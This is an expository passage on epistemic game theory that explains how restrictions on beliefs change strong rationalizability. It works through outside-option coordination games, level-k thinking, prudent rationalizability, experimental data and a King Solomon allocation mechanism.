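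In an example game, Isa chooses Left or Right while Joe chooses to quit or continue. If Joe continues, Isa sees this and can end the game or go down. If she goes down, Joe chooses left or right without having seen her first move. If Isa was certain that Joe would quit and he continues, she needs a new belief about his last choice. Under the forward rule, this belief may depend on whether she went Left or Right, since the two situations lie on different branches. The standard rule requires the same belief in both situations, because she has learned the same thing about Joe in each. The strictest rule also requires her beliefs to fit together as if she could condition on any set of Joe's strategies, including sets that no information set corresponds to.

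Without restrictions on beliefs, all three rules give the same strongly rationalizable strategies. Whether a strategy is a sequential best reply depends only on beliefs at the information sets that the strategy allows. If Isa goes Right, it doesn't matter what she would have believed after going Left. One can change that belief to satisfy the stricter rule, and her strategy remains optimal.

Battigalli and colleagues warn that, with restrictions on beliefs, the result may depend on the rule. Adjusting a belief that no longer affects Isa's choice can take her belief system out of Δ, so the earlier repair is not always possible. In an extreme case, Δ might require Isa to expect Joe to finish with left if she went Left and with right if she went Right, perhaps because she is superstitious about coordination. The forward rule allows such beliefs, and the procedure runs as usual, but no belief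 system satisfies both this requirement and the standard rule, so under the standard rule the solution is empty already in the first round.

Papers differ in which rule they use. The 2003 paper with the short definition uses the forward rule, while the epistemic theorems of Battigalli and Siniscalchi and of Battigalli and Prestipino use the standard one. The two rules impose the same conditions in signaling games, where the receiver moves only once, after a single message. They can differ only when a player's own earlier moves lead to separate information sets that reveal overlapping facts about the opponents.

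## An outside option before a coordination game: how a restriction can change the outcome

Tightening Δ can only shrink the set of strategies that survive the weak procedure, but under the strong procedure it can lead to an outcome that the looser Δ excluded. The standard example is a small coordination game that one player may decline to join.

Ann first chooses between Out, which gives her 3, and In. If she chooses In, Bob sees this, and the two of them then choose B or S at the same time. The letters traditionally stand for Bach and Stravinsky, two concerts that a couple would rather attend together than apart. Ann prefers to meet at B, and Bob prefers to meet at S. In the table, Ann picks the row, Bob picks the column, and Ann's payoff comes first.

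| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| B | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| S | 0, 0 | 1, 5 |

Bob's payoff from Out does not matter, because he makes no decision there. Ann has three strategies worth distinguishing: Out, In-B and In-S. Economists call the game after In the battle of the sexes. The payoffs come from an example in Schipper and Zhou.

### Without restrictions, Ann goes In

In-S gives Ann at most 1, so she prefers Out whatever she believes, and round 1 eliminates In-S. In-B is a best reply if she thinks Bob will choose B with probability at least 3/5, since it then gives her at least 5 × 3/5 = 3, the payoff from Out. Otherwise she prefers Out. After seeing In, Bob does best to choose B if he gives In-B a probability of at least 5/6, and S if he gives it at most 5/6. He may hold either belief, so both of his actions survive.

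In round 2, Bob must strongly believe that Ann plays Out or In-B. Once she has gone In, only In-B is left, so he is certain of it and chooses B. In round 3, Ann is therefore certain that Bob chooses B and expects 5 from In-B, more than the 3 from Out. Only In-B for Ann and B for Bob survive.

Bob infers that Ann plans to meet him at B, because she gave up a sure 3 and could do better only by meeting him there. Any value of Out strictly between 1 and 5 gives the same three rounds.

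The game also has an equilibrium in which Ann stays Out because Bob would choose S. It is subgame perfect, meaning the strategies also form an equilibrium in the part of the game that follows In. But choosing S is rational for Bob only if he believes there is at least a one-in-six chance that Ann has gone In to play S, and a rational Ann never does that. Battigalli and Siniscalchi note that this equilibrium is compatible with rationality and with common certainty of rationality at the start of the game, because Bob may stop believing that Ann is rational once she surprises him by going In. The weak procedure therefore removes only In-S, and the possible outcomes still include Out, a successful meeting at B and a failed one.

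### If Ann is pessimistic enough, she stays Out

Suppose Δ requires Ann to assign S a probability of at least 3/4 and does not restrict Bob's beliefs. Ann's expected payoff is then at most 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 from In-B and at most 1 from In-S. Only Out survives round 1 for Ann, while both of Bob's actions survive.

In round 2 Bob must strongly believe that Ann plays Out, so he is certain of it at the start of the game. If she goes In anyway, none of her surviving strategies fits what he has seen, so the condition no longer applies and he may believe anything about her next move. Both B and S therefore survive again. Ann can still think S likely, and the procedure stops with Out for Ann and both actions for Bob.

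The unrestricted procedure excluded Out in round 3. Restricting Ann's beliefs, with no other change, makes Out the only possible outcome, so the two predictions have no outcome in common.

The minimum doesn't have to be 3/4, but its size matters in an odd way. Let Δ require Ann to assign S a probability of at least $p$.

- With $p=0$ there is no restriction, and she goes In.
- With $0<p\le 2/5$ the solution is empty. Ann can still give B a probability of 3/5, so In-B survives round 1, and Bob concludes in round 2 that In means In-B. In round 3 Ann would have to be certain of B, which Δ forbids.
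- With $p>2/5$ In-B drops out at once and Ann stays Out. This covers an Ann who expects Bob to toss a fair coin, because In-B is then worth only 2.5.

So mild pessimism contradicts the players' reasoning about each other, but severe pessimism does not, because it prevents Bob from making the only inference that could have proved Ann wrong.

### Why a smaller set of beliefs can have this effect

A restriction on Ann's beliefs removes some of her strategies, and the remaining ones may reach fewer of the information sets at which Bob has to explain what he sees. Without restrictions, In-B survives round 1, so Bob must explain In as part of a sensible plan. When only Out survives, he doesn't have to, and S becomes possible again, which supports Ann's decision to stay Out.

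Here the non-monotonicity of strong belief affects what people do. Bob can strongly believe {Out} without strongly believing the larger set {Out, In-B}, because only the larger set contains a strategy that reaches the point at which he moves.

Bob's choice also depends on which belief he gives up after a surprise, as Battigalli and Siniscalchi show with a version of this game. Suppose he starts out certain that Ann is rational and that she expects him to choose S. These beliefs imply that she will choose Out, so he cannot keep both if she goes In. If he decides that she expected B, he will choose B. If he decides that she is irrational, he can expect anything from her and may well choose S.

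When Ann's pessimism is transparent, Bob never questions it, so he has to question her rationality. One can reasonably doubt this assumption about Bob. If he gave her rationality priority over the restriction, as some theories of agreements assume, he would choose B, and Ann would have no good reason to be pessimistic.

In *On non-monotonic strategic reasoning*, Catonini (2018) traces the problem to beliefs about moves that end up off the path of play. Ann is pessimistic about what Bob would do after In. Once she is sure to stay Out, the elimination stops refining his behaviour there, so she never has to check her belief against what a more sophisticated Bob would do. Some restrictions avoid this problem. *Monotonicity and Robust Implementation Under Forward‐Induction Reasoning* (2026), for instance, proves that the predicted paths do narrow when the restrictions concern only initial beliefs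 about payoff types.

A modeller can also impose such a restriction by accident. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with a small state space in which Ann is certain in every state that Bob will choose S. If Ann is rational, she therefore never goes In. Strong belief in her rationality then does not constrain Bob after In, and Out becomes consistent with forward induction.

### When one restriction is too few

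Now leave Ann's beliefs alone and restrict Bob's. If Ann goes In, he must be certain that she will choose S.

In round 1 Bob keeps only S, because Δ requires him to be certain of In-S after In, and against In-S he gets 5 from S and nothing from B. Ann keeps Out and In-B, because she can still expect Bob to play B. In round 2 Bob must strongly believe that Ann plays one of these two strategies, so after In he has to be certain of In-B. But Δ still requires him to be certain of In-S. He cannot be certain of both, so he has no strategies left and the solution is empty.

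A second restriction, added to this one, requires Ann to be certain that Bob will choose S. In-B is now eliminated in round 1, leaving Out for Ann and S for Bob. In round 2, none of Ann's surviving strategies reaches Bob's information set, so he can still hold the belief that Δ requires there. Ann's belief that Bob would choose S is correct. The procedure stops with {Out} × {S}.

Adding a restriction makes the solution nonempty again. The clash in the first version arose because Bob could sensibly explain In by In-B, but believing that explanation would have violated Δ. The extra restriction removes the explanation, so the clash disappears. An analyst who finds an empty solution therefore shouldn't assume that loosening Δ is the remedy.

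The result reproduces the equilibrium in which Ann stays Out for fear of S. Sustaining this equilibrium requires Bob to be certain, if Ann goes In, that she expected him to play S and gave up a payoff of 3 to get 1. This belief is consistent, but it is a very uncharitable reading of her move.

Adding a restriction on Ann's beliefs does not resolve every clash. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) gives an example that amounts to requiring Bob to be certain of In-S from the start of the game. Every strategy is consistent with the start of the game, so Bob must also be certain there that Ann plays a strategy that has survived so far. These requirements contradict each other, because In-S never survives round 1, whatever Ann is allowed to believe. If the restriction applies only to what Bob would believe after In, a further restriction on Ann can remove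 the contradiction, because her surviving strategies may then all avoid In.

Under the weak procedure, restricting only Bob's beliefs gives {Out} × {S}. Bob can start out certain that Ann will choose Out, then switch to believing that her strategy is In-S if she unexpectedly chooses In.

### Which sets of strategies some Δ can produce

A game has infinitely many possible restriction sets, so nobody can try them one by one. Battigalli and Friedenberg found a way round this for games with two players. Take a set $Q_1$ of strategies for one player and a set $Q_2$ for the other. Together they form an *extensive-form best response set* if, for each player $i$ and each strategy $s_i$ in $Q_i$, there is a belief system $\mu_i$ that meets three conditions:

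1. $s_i$ is a sequential best reply to $\mu_i$;
2. $\mu_i$ strongly believes $Q_{-i}$, the opponent's set;
3. every sequential best reply to $\mu_i$ belongs to $Q_i$.

They prove that strong Δ-rationalizability yields each of these sets, including the empty set, for some Δ, and never yields any other set.

In Ann and Bob's game we can find all the nonempty ones by hand. In-S is never a best reply, so Ann's set can contain only Out and In-B. Suppose it contains In-B. Then Bob must be certain of In-B after In, and his set can only be {B}. Ann must then be certain of B, so her set can only be {In-B}. Suppose instead that her set is {Out}. Bob is unconstrained after In, so B and S are both open to him. His set cannot be {B} alone, because Ann would then be certain of B and go In. That leaves three possibilities:

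- {In-B} × {B}, which results when there is no restriction;
- {Out} × {B, S}, which results when Ann gives S at least 3/4;
- {Out} × {S}, which results when Ann is certain of S and Bob, after In, is certain that she will choose S.

To prove the general result, we take a set $Q_1\times Q_2$ that meets the three conditions and build a Δ for it. For each strategy $s_i$ in $Q_i$, we pick one belief system that meets the conditions, and we let $\Delta_i$ contain only these belief systems. By condition 1, every strategy in $Q_i$ survives round 1, and by condition 3, no other strategy does, so the round-1 survivors are exactly $Q_1\times Q_2$. By condition 2, every belief system in Δ already strongly believes the opponent's survivors, so no later round removes any strategies.

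For the other direction, let $Q_1\times Q_2$ be the final survivors for any given Δ. Each surviving strategy is a sequential best reply to some belief system in Δ that strongly believes the survivors of every round, including the last. This gives conditions 1 and 2. Any other best reply to the same belief system also survives every round, because that belief system meets the requirements of every round. This gives condition 3. The argument requires the full version of the procedure. In the naïve version, a belief system that meets the requirements of the last round may not meet those of an earlier one, so another best reply to it may already have been eliminated.

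The result fails without condition 3, as Battigalli and Friedenberg illustrate with another outside-option game, in which Ann can go In with Up, Middle or Down and Bob can answer Left, Centre or Right. Right is never rational for Bob, and In-Down is never rational for Ann. Out is optimal for Ann only if she thinks Left and Centre equally likely, and with that belief In-Up and In-Middle are exactly as good as Out. The set {Out} × {Left, Centre} meets conditions 1 and 2, because Bob, surprised by In, may give In-Down enough weight to make Left worthwhile. But any Δ that lets Ann keep Out also lets her keep In-Up and In-Middle. Bob must then attribute In to one of those two strategies, and his only best reply is Centre. Ann can therefore no longer think Left as likely as Centre, so no belief she can still hold makes Out optimal.

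The proof also shows that finite restriction sets are enough, with one belief system for each surviving strategy. In a finite game, an analyst can therefore check the finitely many candidate sets instead of the infinitely many Δs.

Restrictions on beliefs about beliefs add nothing to the list. Battigalli and Friedenberg consider every possible state space, including those that limit what Ann may think about Bob's beliefs. The strategies consistent with rationality and common strong belief in rationality always form an extensive-form best response set, so some Δ that restricts only beliefs about strategies also produces them. Collecting all the beliefs about strategies that appear in the state space does not always give that Δ. In one of their examples, running the procedure on those beliefs yields a set that has no strategy pairs in common with the correct one.

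Battigalli and Prestipino extend the characterization to any number of players and to private information about payoffs. In *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg develop an iterative version for players who carry out only a fixed number of steps of the reasoning.

### Can an analyst obtain any outcome?

If one Δ makes Ann stay Out and another makes her go In, an analyst could choose whichever gives the answer she wants. This is a serious worry. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that, in games where everybody sees all past moves and a player whose choice decides between two endings is never indifferent between them, every subgame-perfect equilibrium without randomization corresponds to the solution under some Δ. So in this large class of games, forward induction under a freely chosen Δ excludes none of these equilibria.

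Some Δs even support outcomes that are worse for everyone. In another of their examples, Ann can end the game at once with 2 for each player or pass the move to Bob. He can stop or pass it back, in which case Ann can secure 3 for each of them. Backward induction gives both players 3. But if Ann is certain that Bob would stop, she ends the game at once, and both get 2 although their interests coincide. If she passed instead, Bob would have to conclude that she was irrational. He might then stop because he expects her to choose badly at the last move too.

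This depends on Ann making both the odd move and the last one. If a third player, Charlie, makes the last move instead, and Bob judges Ann and Charlie separately, then Ann's odd move gives Bob no reason to doubt Charlie, and only the backward-induction outcome remains.

But some outcomes cannot occur in a nonempty solution under any Δ. In the game with the outside option, no nonempty solution has the players meeting at S or failing to coordinate after In. In the dollar game, Ann takes the first dollar in every nonempty solution. If Leave-Take survived, Bob would have to believe that Ann was playing it when he saw her leave the dollar. He would then take the two dollars, and Ann, expecting this, would take the first dollar instead. Requiring Ann to believe that Bob is patient could therefore only empty the solution or leave her behavior unchanged. Battigalli and Friedenberg show that in a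 finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every period under every Δ with a nonempty solution, so assuming that the players expect cooperation cannot produce it.

They answer the worry about freedom by saying that Δ describes the context of the game, such as a convention or a shared history. Their example is a society with a "lady's choice" convention, where everyone expects a woman in such a coordination game to try for her favourite outcome. The man has the outside option in their example, so with the roles used here, the convention would make Ann certain that Bob will choose S. The convention restricts only what people expect, so Bob can still choose B if he takes In as a sign that Ann will choose B. The solution is therefore {Out} × {B, S}. Schipper and Zhou likewise suggest that such restrictions were meant to model equilibrium conventions.

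This is a reasonable answer, but the analyst still has to show that the convention exists and that it applies to this game. If everyone in the record of past play chose Out, the record contains no evidence about what Bob does after In. The evidence would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from couples who did not have the option of staying at home. Even that evidence might not apply to this game, because Ann gave up 3 to be there while those couples gave up nothing, and Bob may infer something about her plans from this.

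With more than two players, some restriction sets are even harder to defend. In the online appendix to *Non-binding agreements and forward induction reasoning*, Catonini (2015) discusses a game in which Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan move in turn. If Ann stops the game, she, Bob and Carol get 1 each. If Bob stops it, the same three get 2 each. If Carol stops it, she and Bob get 3 each and Ann gets nothing. If nobody stops it, Dan decides whether Bob and Carol get 4 each or nothing, and his own payoff is the same either way.

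Under some Δ, Ann continues and Bob stops. This Δ requires Bob to be certain that Dan would give them nothing, and Carol to be certain that Dan would give them 4. Bob expects Carol to continue and Dan to give him nothing, so he stops. If Bob and Carol agreed about Dan, Bob would do better to continue, expecting 4 if they both trusted Dan and 3 if neither did. The predicted outcome therefore depends on their disagreement, and, as Catonini points out, no agreement among the players could produce it.

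An analyst who knows the context can express it as restrictions Δ on the players' beliefs and run the procedure. If she has reason to think the players rule nothing out, she should run the procedure without restrictions. If she does not know what they take for granted, Battigalli and Friedenberg advise her to consider all the extensive-form best response sets. For Ann and Bob, she could then say only that Ann will either stay Out, or go In and meet Bob at B.

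## Uniform beliefs and level-k thinking: a restriction that usually leaves nothing

Giving Ann and Bob 50-50 beliefs about each other is an extremely tight restriction, because it allows each player exactly one belief system. In most games it leaves no solution. Experimental economists often start from this assumption, and an analyst who has no idea what the players expect of each other might choose it because it looks neutral.

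Schipper and Zhou demonstrate this with another version of Ann and Bob's game. The only change is the value of Out. It was 3 for Ann, and it is now less than she gets from either meeting, say 0.5. (Meeting still gives 5 to the player who prefers that concert and 1 to the other, and missing each other gives both nothing.)

Without restrictions, the procedure removes only Out. It does so in round 1 because, whatever Ann believes about Bob, either In-B or In-S gives her at least 5/6.

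If Δ requires uniform beliefs, Ann must assign probability 1/2 to each of B and S, and Bob, if he sees In, must assign probability 1/2 to each of In-B and In-S. In round 1, Ann expects a payoff of 2.5 from In-B and 0.5 from each of her other strategies, so she keeps only In-B. Bob expects 2.5 from S and 0.5 from B, so he keeps only S. In round 2, Ann must be certain that Bob plays S, and Bob must be certain that Ann plays In-B. Δ allows neither belief, so all the remaining strategies of both players are eliminated.

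50-50 beliefs become a problem only when they are transparent. If Bob knows that Ann is rational and that she thinks he is equally likely to choose B or S, he can infer that she will choose B. He then has no reason to think that she is equally likely to choose either.

### When one belief per player is enough

The same reasoning gives a general rule for two-player games. Suppose Δ allows player 1 only the belief system $\mu_1$ and player 2 only $\mu_2$, and write $\rho_i(\mu_i)$ for the sequential best replies to $\mu_i$. Round 1 leaves exactly $\rho_1(\mu_1)$ and $\rho_2(\mu_2)$. In round 2 player 1 still has only $\mu_1$ to work with. If $\mu_1$ strongly believes $\rho_2(\mu_2)$, all of player 1's strategies survive again. If it does not, none of them do. The solution is therefore nonempty exactly when

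$$\mu_1 \text{ strongly believes } \rho_2(\mu_2)\quad\text{and}\quad \mu_2 \text{ strongly believes } \rho_1(\mu_1).$$

When this holds, round 2 removes no strategies and the procedure stops at round 1.

In a game where both players move once, at the same time, we can read player 1's belief as a random strategy for player 2, and player 2's belief as a random strategy for player 1. The condition then requires each strategy to use only best replies to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Since a rational Ann always goes in when Out is worth 0.5, the players' beliefs must also form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which they choose between B and S. Only three pairs of beliefs satisfy this. Both players can be certain of meeting at B, or both can be certain of meeting at S. In the third pair, Ann gives B a probability of 1/6 and Bob gives In-B a probability of 5/6, which leaves both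 of them indifferent between the two concerts.

Uniform beliefs pass the test in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A 50-50 belief makes each player indifferent, so both actions survive and the belief remains allowed. But in a variant that Schipper and Zhou use, one of each player's winning payoffs is 2 instead of 1, so each player has a single best reply to the 50-50 belief. By the rule above, the solution is then empty.

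The condition is easier to meet in games played over time, because strong belief does not constrain what a player thinks after a move that is not part of any of the opponent's best replies. This is why, with Out worth 3, Ann could be certain of S while Bob would have taken In to mean that she planned to play S.

A milder restriction requires only that each player give every strategy of the opponent some positive probability at the start of the game, which economists call full support. It conflicts with the procedure in the same way as uniformity. If round 1 removes even one of Bob's strategies, Ann must give that strategy probability zero in round 2, which Δ forbids, so no solution is left. If round 1 removes no strategies, round 2 adds no new condition and the procedure stops. A nonempty solution therefore contains every strategy in the game. Lowering the required probability does not help,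 because any positive probability conflicts with the zero required in round 2.

Requiring positive probability for every payoff type does not cause this problem, because rationality rules out strategies, not types.

Schipper and Zhou concede that their example treats Δ "in a somewhat unfair way", since they think Δ was meant to model equilibrium conventions, not uniform beliefs. The rule for single beliefs supports them, because a convention gives each player a belief that fits what the other will do given her own belief. Two 50-50 beliefs fit each other in this way only by coincidence.

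### Strong level-k thinking

Rosemarie Nagel and others developed level-k thinking in the 1990s to explain how people play unfamiliar games in the laboratory. A level-1 player best replies to some fixed guess about the opponent, often a uniform one. A level-2 player best replies to a level-1 player, and so on. The guess describes an imaginary "level-0" player. Players above level 1 don't need to share this guess, so the uniform belief is not transparent and the contradiction disappears.

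Imposing Δ in round 1 only and running the rest of the procedure as usual is not enough to get the same effect. In round 2 Ann must be certain of S, and her only remaining strategy, In-B, is not a best reply to S. Schipper and Zhou write that the round-1 strategies survive this version, and then object that Ann ought to switch to In-S. But by their own definition her strategy has to be a best reply to her current belief, so In-B is already eliminated. Either way, a player must also be free to return to strategies that she discarded earlier.

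Their own concept, strong level-k thinking, makes both changes. Fix a first-level belief system $\mu_i^1$ for each player and let $L_i^1$ be the set of best replies to it. For a player of level $k\ge 2$ at information set $h$, let $\ell(h)$ be the highest level below $k$ at which some opponents' strategies reach $h$. The player must then satisfy

$$\mu_i(L_{-i}^{\ell(h)}\mid h)=1,$$

and if no lower level reaches $h$, she falls back on her first-level belief there. $L_i^k$ contains the sequential best replies to all such belief systems, whether or not they belong to $L_i^{k-1}$. The player credits a surprising opponent with the highest level that fits the move, much as in strong rationalizability, but never with a level as high as her own.

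With uniform first-level beliefs, the results depend heavily on what Out is worth to Ann. Each cell in the table gives Ann's strategy, then Bob's.

| Value of Out | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Strong rationalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In-B, S | In-S, B | In-B, S | In-S, B | In-B or In-S, B or S |
| 2 | In-B, S | Out, B | In-B, B | In-B, B | In-B, B |
| 3 | Out, S | Out, S | Out, S | Out, S | In-B, B |

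In the first row, the players' choices cycle as the level rises. Two players of the same level always miss each other, and players one level apart always meet. Schipper and Zhou compare such cycles to a 1928 passage by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, in which Sherlock Holmes and Moriarty each try to predict at which station the other will get off the train. Every further step of reasoning reverses the answer. Schipper and Zhou expect it to be hard to derive strong level-k thinking from assumptions about what the players believe about each other.

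In the second row, a level-2 Ann stays out, so a level-3 Bob who sees In concludes that she is at level 1 and plans to play B. In the third row, a level-1 Ann also stays out, so no lower level can explain In. Bob falls back on the coin toss and chooses S.

The change between the last two rows comes at 2.5, In-B's average payoff against a coin toss. The prediction of strong rationalizability is the same above and below 2.5. Strong level-k thinking is therefore more testable, because an experimenter controls how much money Out pays, but also more fragile, because the experimenter doesn't control how much a participant values a sure payment.

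"Uniform" play by a level-0 Ann can be defined in different ways. If she tosses a coin at each of her information sets, she stays out half the time and plays In-B and In-S a quarter of the time each. If she picks at random among her three reduced strategies, each has probability one third. In both cases Bob gives equal probability to B and S after In, so the table does not change. The definition would matter in the cognitive hierarchy model of Lin and Palfrey, where a player gives positive probability to every lower level and updates by Bayes' rule. There, In is stronger evidence of a level-0 Ann if such an Ann goes in two thirds of the time rather than half. Battigalli (2022), in *Reduced Strategies and Cognitive Hierarchies in the Extensive and Normal Form*, shows that when that model gives different answers for full and reduced strategies, the only cause is how level-0 players randomize.

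In games where everyone moves once, Δ can include the anchor, which is economists' term for the first guess. Liu and Ziegler (2025), in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning*, treat each player's level as a payoff type. Δ requires anyone who thinks she may be facing a level-0 opponent to expect that type to follow the anchor, and it requires each player to be certain that the opponent is exactly one level below her. A level-1 Ann then expects a coin toss, while a level-2 Ann expects a level-1 Bob, who plays S. These beliefs belong to different types, so they do not conflict, provided the procedure never removes the level-0 type's actions. It would not remove them if that type were indifferent among them.

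After enough rounds, Liu and Ziegler obtain exactly the predictions of the standard level-k model. Their players can reason to any depth and only appear limited because each believes the opponent is less sophisticated. In a looser version, players are certain only that the opponent's level is lower than their own. If the analyst also allows every possible anchor, this version rules out only dominated actions. Much of the precision of level-k predictions therefore comes from fixing the anchor and assuming that players believe the opponent is exactly one level below them.

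### Prudent rationalizability

A full-support requirement fails because it stays the same while the set of surviving strategies shrinks. In *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper update the requirement each round. If some of the opponents' remaining strategies reach an information set, a player's belief there must give positive probability to all of those strategies and no others. A strategy survives the round if it survived the previous one and is a best reply to a belief system that meets this requirement.

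Ann and Bob's game shows the effect when Out is worth exactly 1. If Ann is certain that Bob will choose S, In-S is as good as Out, so it survives strong rationalizability along with every other strategy, and there is no prediction. If Ann is prudent, she gives B some probability, which makes In-S worse than Out and eliminates it in round 1. In round 2 Bob takes In to mean In-B and chooses B. In round 3 Ann chooses In-B, so the prediction is that they meet at B.

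This procedure, known as iterated admissibility, never leaves a player without strategies in a finite game. Each round removes exactly the strategies that are weakly dominated given what is left, and a finite set of strategies always contains one that is not weakly dominated.

But more caution does not always narrow the prediction. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper conjectured that every outcome of prudent rationalizability is also an outcome of strong rationalizability. Schipper reports in *Conditional Dominance in Games with Unawareness* (2011, last revised April 2026) that a 2024 result by Catonini refutes this. An incautious strategy may be the only good explanation for a surprising move. Once prudence removes that strategy, the player who sees the move can draw a different conclusion.

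In the example above, the original definition requires Bob to give positive probability to all three of Ann's strategies in round 1, but only to Out and In-B in round 2. No single belief does both, so a surviving strategy may need a different belief in each round, and the definition needs a separate condition to keep eliminated strategies from returning. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, removes this problem by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every positive real number. A player cautiously believes a set of strategies if she considers each strategy in the set infinitely more likely than everything outside it. She "c-strongly" believes the set if she does so at every information set that does not contradict it. Round $n$ then keeps the best replies to belief systems under which the player c-strongly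 believes the survivors of all earlier rounds.

With Out worth 1, Bob can now give In-S an infinitesimal probability after In and still choose B. He rules nothing out but is practically sure of In-B, so one belief system can satisfy all the rounds at once. De Vito proves that this version keeps the same strategies in every round as the original definition and as iterated admissibility. A full account of the reasoning in terms of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs is still in progress. De Vito reports that the necessary state space exists and expects the conditions to follow.

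### What the experiments can separate

Schipper and Zhou reanalysed three experiments with an outside option to see how people play such games. A Δ that imposes uniform beliefs on both players has an empty solution in all three games, so there is no prediction to compare with the data. They instead compare the data with the predictions of strong rationalizability and of strong level-k thinking with uniform first-level beliefs.

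In the earliest experiment, published by Russell Cooper and colleagues in 1993, participants in 21 cohorts played 22 periods, alternating between the two roles and meeting new anonymous partners from their own cohort. Behaviour differed significantly between the first 11 periods and the last 11, and the published figures cover only the last 11. Cooper and colleagues also ran a game much like the one in which Out is worth 0.5. Schipper and Zhou omitted it because, in that game, strong level-k thinking coincides with ordinary level-k thinking and strong rationalizability excludes too little.

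Balkenborg and Nagel (2016) ran 13 sessions with 154 students in total. Participants kept the same role for 50 rounds, with a new random partner each round, and then played one more round in which they stated complete strategies. Each game began with a chance move that decided whether Ann's outside option was available, and the reanalysis covers the cases where it was.

Evdokimov and Rustichini (2016) had 230 participants, whose roles could change between rounds. Out gave each player 7, one meeting gave Ann 10 and Bob 5, and the other gave Ann 5 and Bob 10. Ann received no feedback about Bob's choices, and Bob learned only whether Ann had gone in.

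The table translates the choices into Ann and Bob's labels, in per cent. The shares for In-S are what remains after the other two.

| Experiment | Out | In-B | In-S | Bob: B | Bob: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 20 | 78 | 2 | 92 | 8 |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 88 | 2 | 10 | 57 | 43 |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 62 | 36 | 2 | 78 | 22 |

From the third round on, strong rationalizability predicts In-B and B in all three games. In the game of Cooper and colleagues, strong level-k thinking makes the same prediction from level 3. Both concepts therefore account for 78 per cent of Ann's choices and 92 per cent of Bob's, so we cannot use that experiment to determine whether people start from uniform beliefs.

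It does allow a comparison with ordinary level-k thinking, in which Bob does not revise his view of Ann's level when she moves. Such a level-3 Bob expects Out and is indifferent between B and S, so the model fits all of his choices. Schipper and Zhou interpret the gap between 100 and 92 per cent as the share of Bobs who do not reason by forward induction. This is weak evidence, because a model that excludes nothing always fits, and the 8 per cent who chose S may be level-1 players.

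The other two experiments separate the concepts. Strong level-k thinking predicts Out and S at every level in both. In Balkenborg and Nagel's data, it accounts for 88 per cent of Ann's choices and 43 per cent of Bob's, while strong rationalizability accounts for 2 and 57 per cent. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's data, strong level-k thinking accounts for 62 and 22 per cent, and strong rationalizability for 36 and 78. The uniform belief therefore fits Ann's choices better, and forward induction fits Bob's better. Schipper and Zhou suggest that assigning equal probabilities is natural for someone who knows nothing about her partner, but less so for someone who has just watched the partner move.

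Ann's choice of Out is weak evidence for a uniform belief, though. In Evdokimov and Rustichini's game, In-B beats Out only if Ann gives B a probability above 0.7, so she also stays out if she gives it 0.6. Against the Bobs she faced, In-B would have earned 7.8 on average. But a risk-averse Ann might still prefer the sure 7 from Out, and without feedback she couldn't have known that average.

Bob's choice of B is also hard to interpret in Balkenborg and Nagel's data. Only about 12 per cent of Anns went in, and most of those then chose S, which is never rational for them. S is Bob's best reply even if Ann is equally likely to choose B or S, so it was his best reply to these Anns. The 57 per cent of Bobs who chose B made the choice that forward induction recommends, but they expected Ann to go in and choose B, which few Anns planned to do.

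A Δ that makes Ann pessimistic and leaves Bob unrestricted would also fit these two experiments. Its solution is Out for Ann and either action for Bob, which covers 88 and 62 per cent of Ann's choices. It covers all of Bob's choices, but only because it allows both of his actions. The data are choices pooled over many rounds, and different beliefs can lead to the same choice. Evdokimov and Rustichini asked their participants what they believed, but Schipper and Zhou did not have the answers. Those answers could show whether the people who stayed out thought B and S equally likely.

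## Awarding an object to the person who values it most: restrictions that guarantee a solution

Requiring Ann to expect patience from Bob, or giving both players 50-50 beliefs, left the game without a solution. Battigalli and Siniscalchi state a general result that this never happens in a finite game if the restrictions concern only initial beliefs about payoff types. One of their examples shows how much such restrictions can achieve.

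The example alludes to the biblical story in which two women claim the same baby and King Solomon must find out which is the mother. Perry and Reny's *A General Solution to King Solomon's Dilemma* describes a mechanism for many people that gives an object, at no cost, to the person who values it most. Players reach this outcome by repeatedly discarding weakly dominated strategies, provided it is common knowledge that the person who values the object most knows that he does. Battigalli and Siniscalchi consider the two-person case and include this knowledge in the restrictions Δ.

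### The mechanism

Ann values the object at 2 or 3, and Bob values it at 1 or 2. Each knows their own value, and both know that Ann's is strictly higher. The planner knows only that one of them values the object more, so the rules have to treat them alike.

Ann and Bob first decide simultaneously whether to enter. If only one enters, that person gets the object for free. If neither does, the planner keeps it. If both enter, each pays a fee $e$, strictly between 0 and 1/4, and they then submit sealed bids of 1, 2 or 3. The higher bidder gets the object and pays their own bid. If they tie, each has a 1/4 chance of getting the object at the price they bid, and there is a 1/2 chance that nobody gets it.

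Δ contains the following restrictions, all of which concern beliefs at the start of the game:

- If Ann's value is 2, she is certain that Bob's is 1.
- If Bob's value is 2, he is certain that Ann's is 3.
- If Ann's value is 3, she gives positive probability to both of Bob's possible values.
- If Bob's value is 1, he gives positive probability to both of Ann's possible values.

Δ does not restrict what either of them expects the other to do. The next table gives a bidder's expected payoff in the auction, before subtracting the fee.

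| Own value | Own bid | Other bids 1 | Other bids 2 | Other bids 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 | −0.5 |

### Five rounds of elimination

Write In-1 for the strategy of entering and bidding 1 if there is an auction, and define In-2 and In-3 in the same way.

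In round 1, anyone who values the object at 1 or 2 loses money on average by bidding 3 but could earn 0 by bidding their own value. This eliminates In-3 for both types of Bob and for Ann if her value is 2. If Ann's value is 3, she earns 0 by bidding 3, and she cannot do better if she is certain that Bob also bids 3. All her strategies survive in that case.

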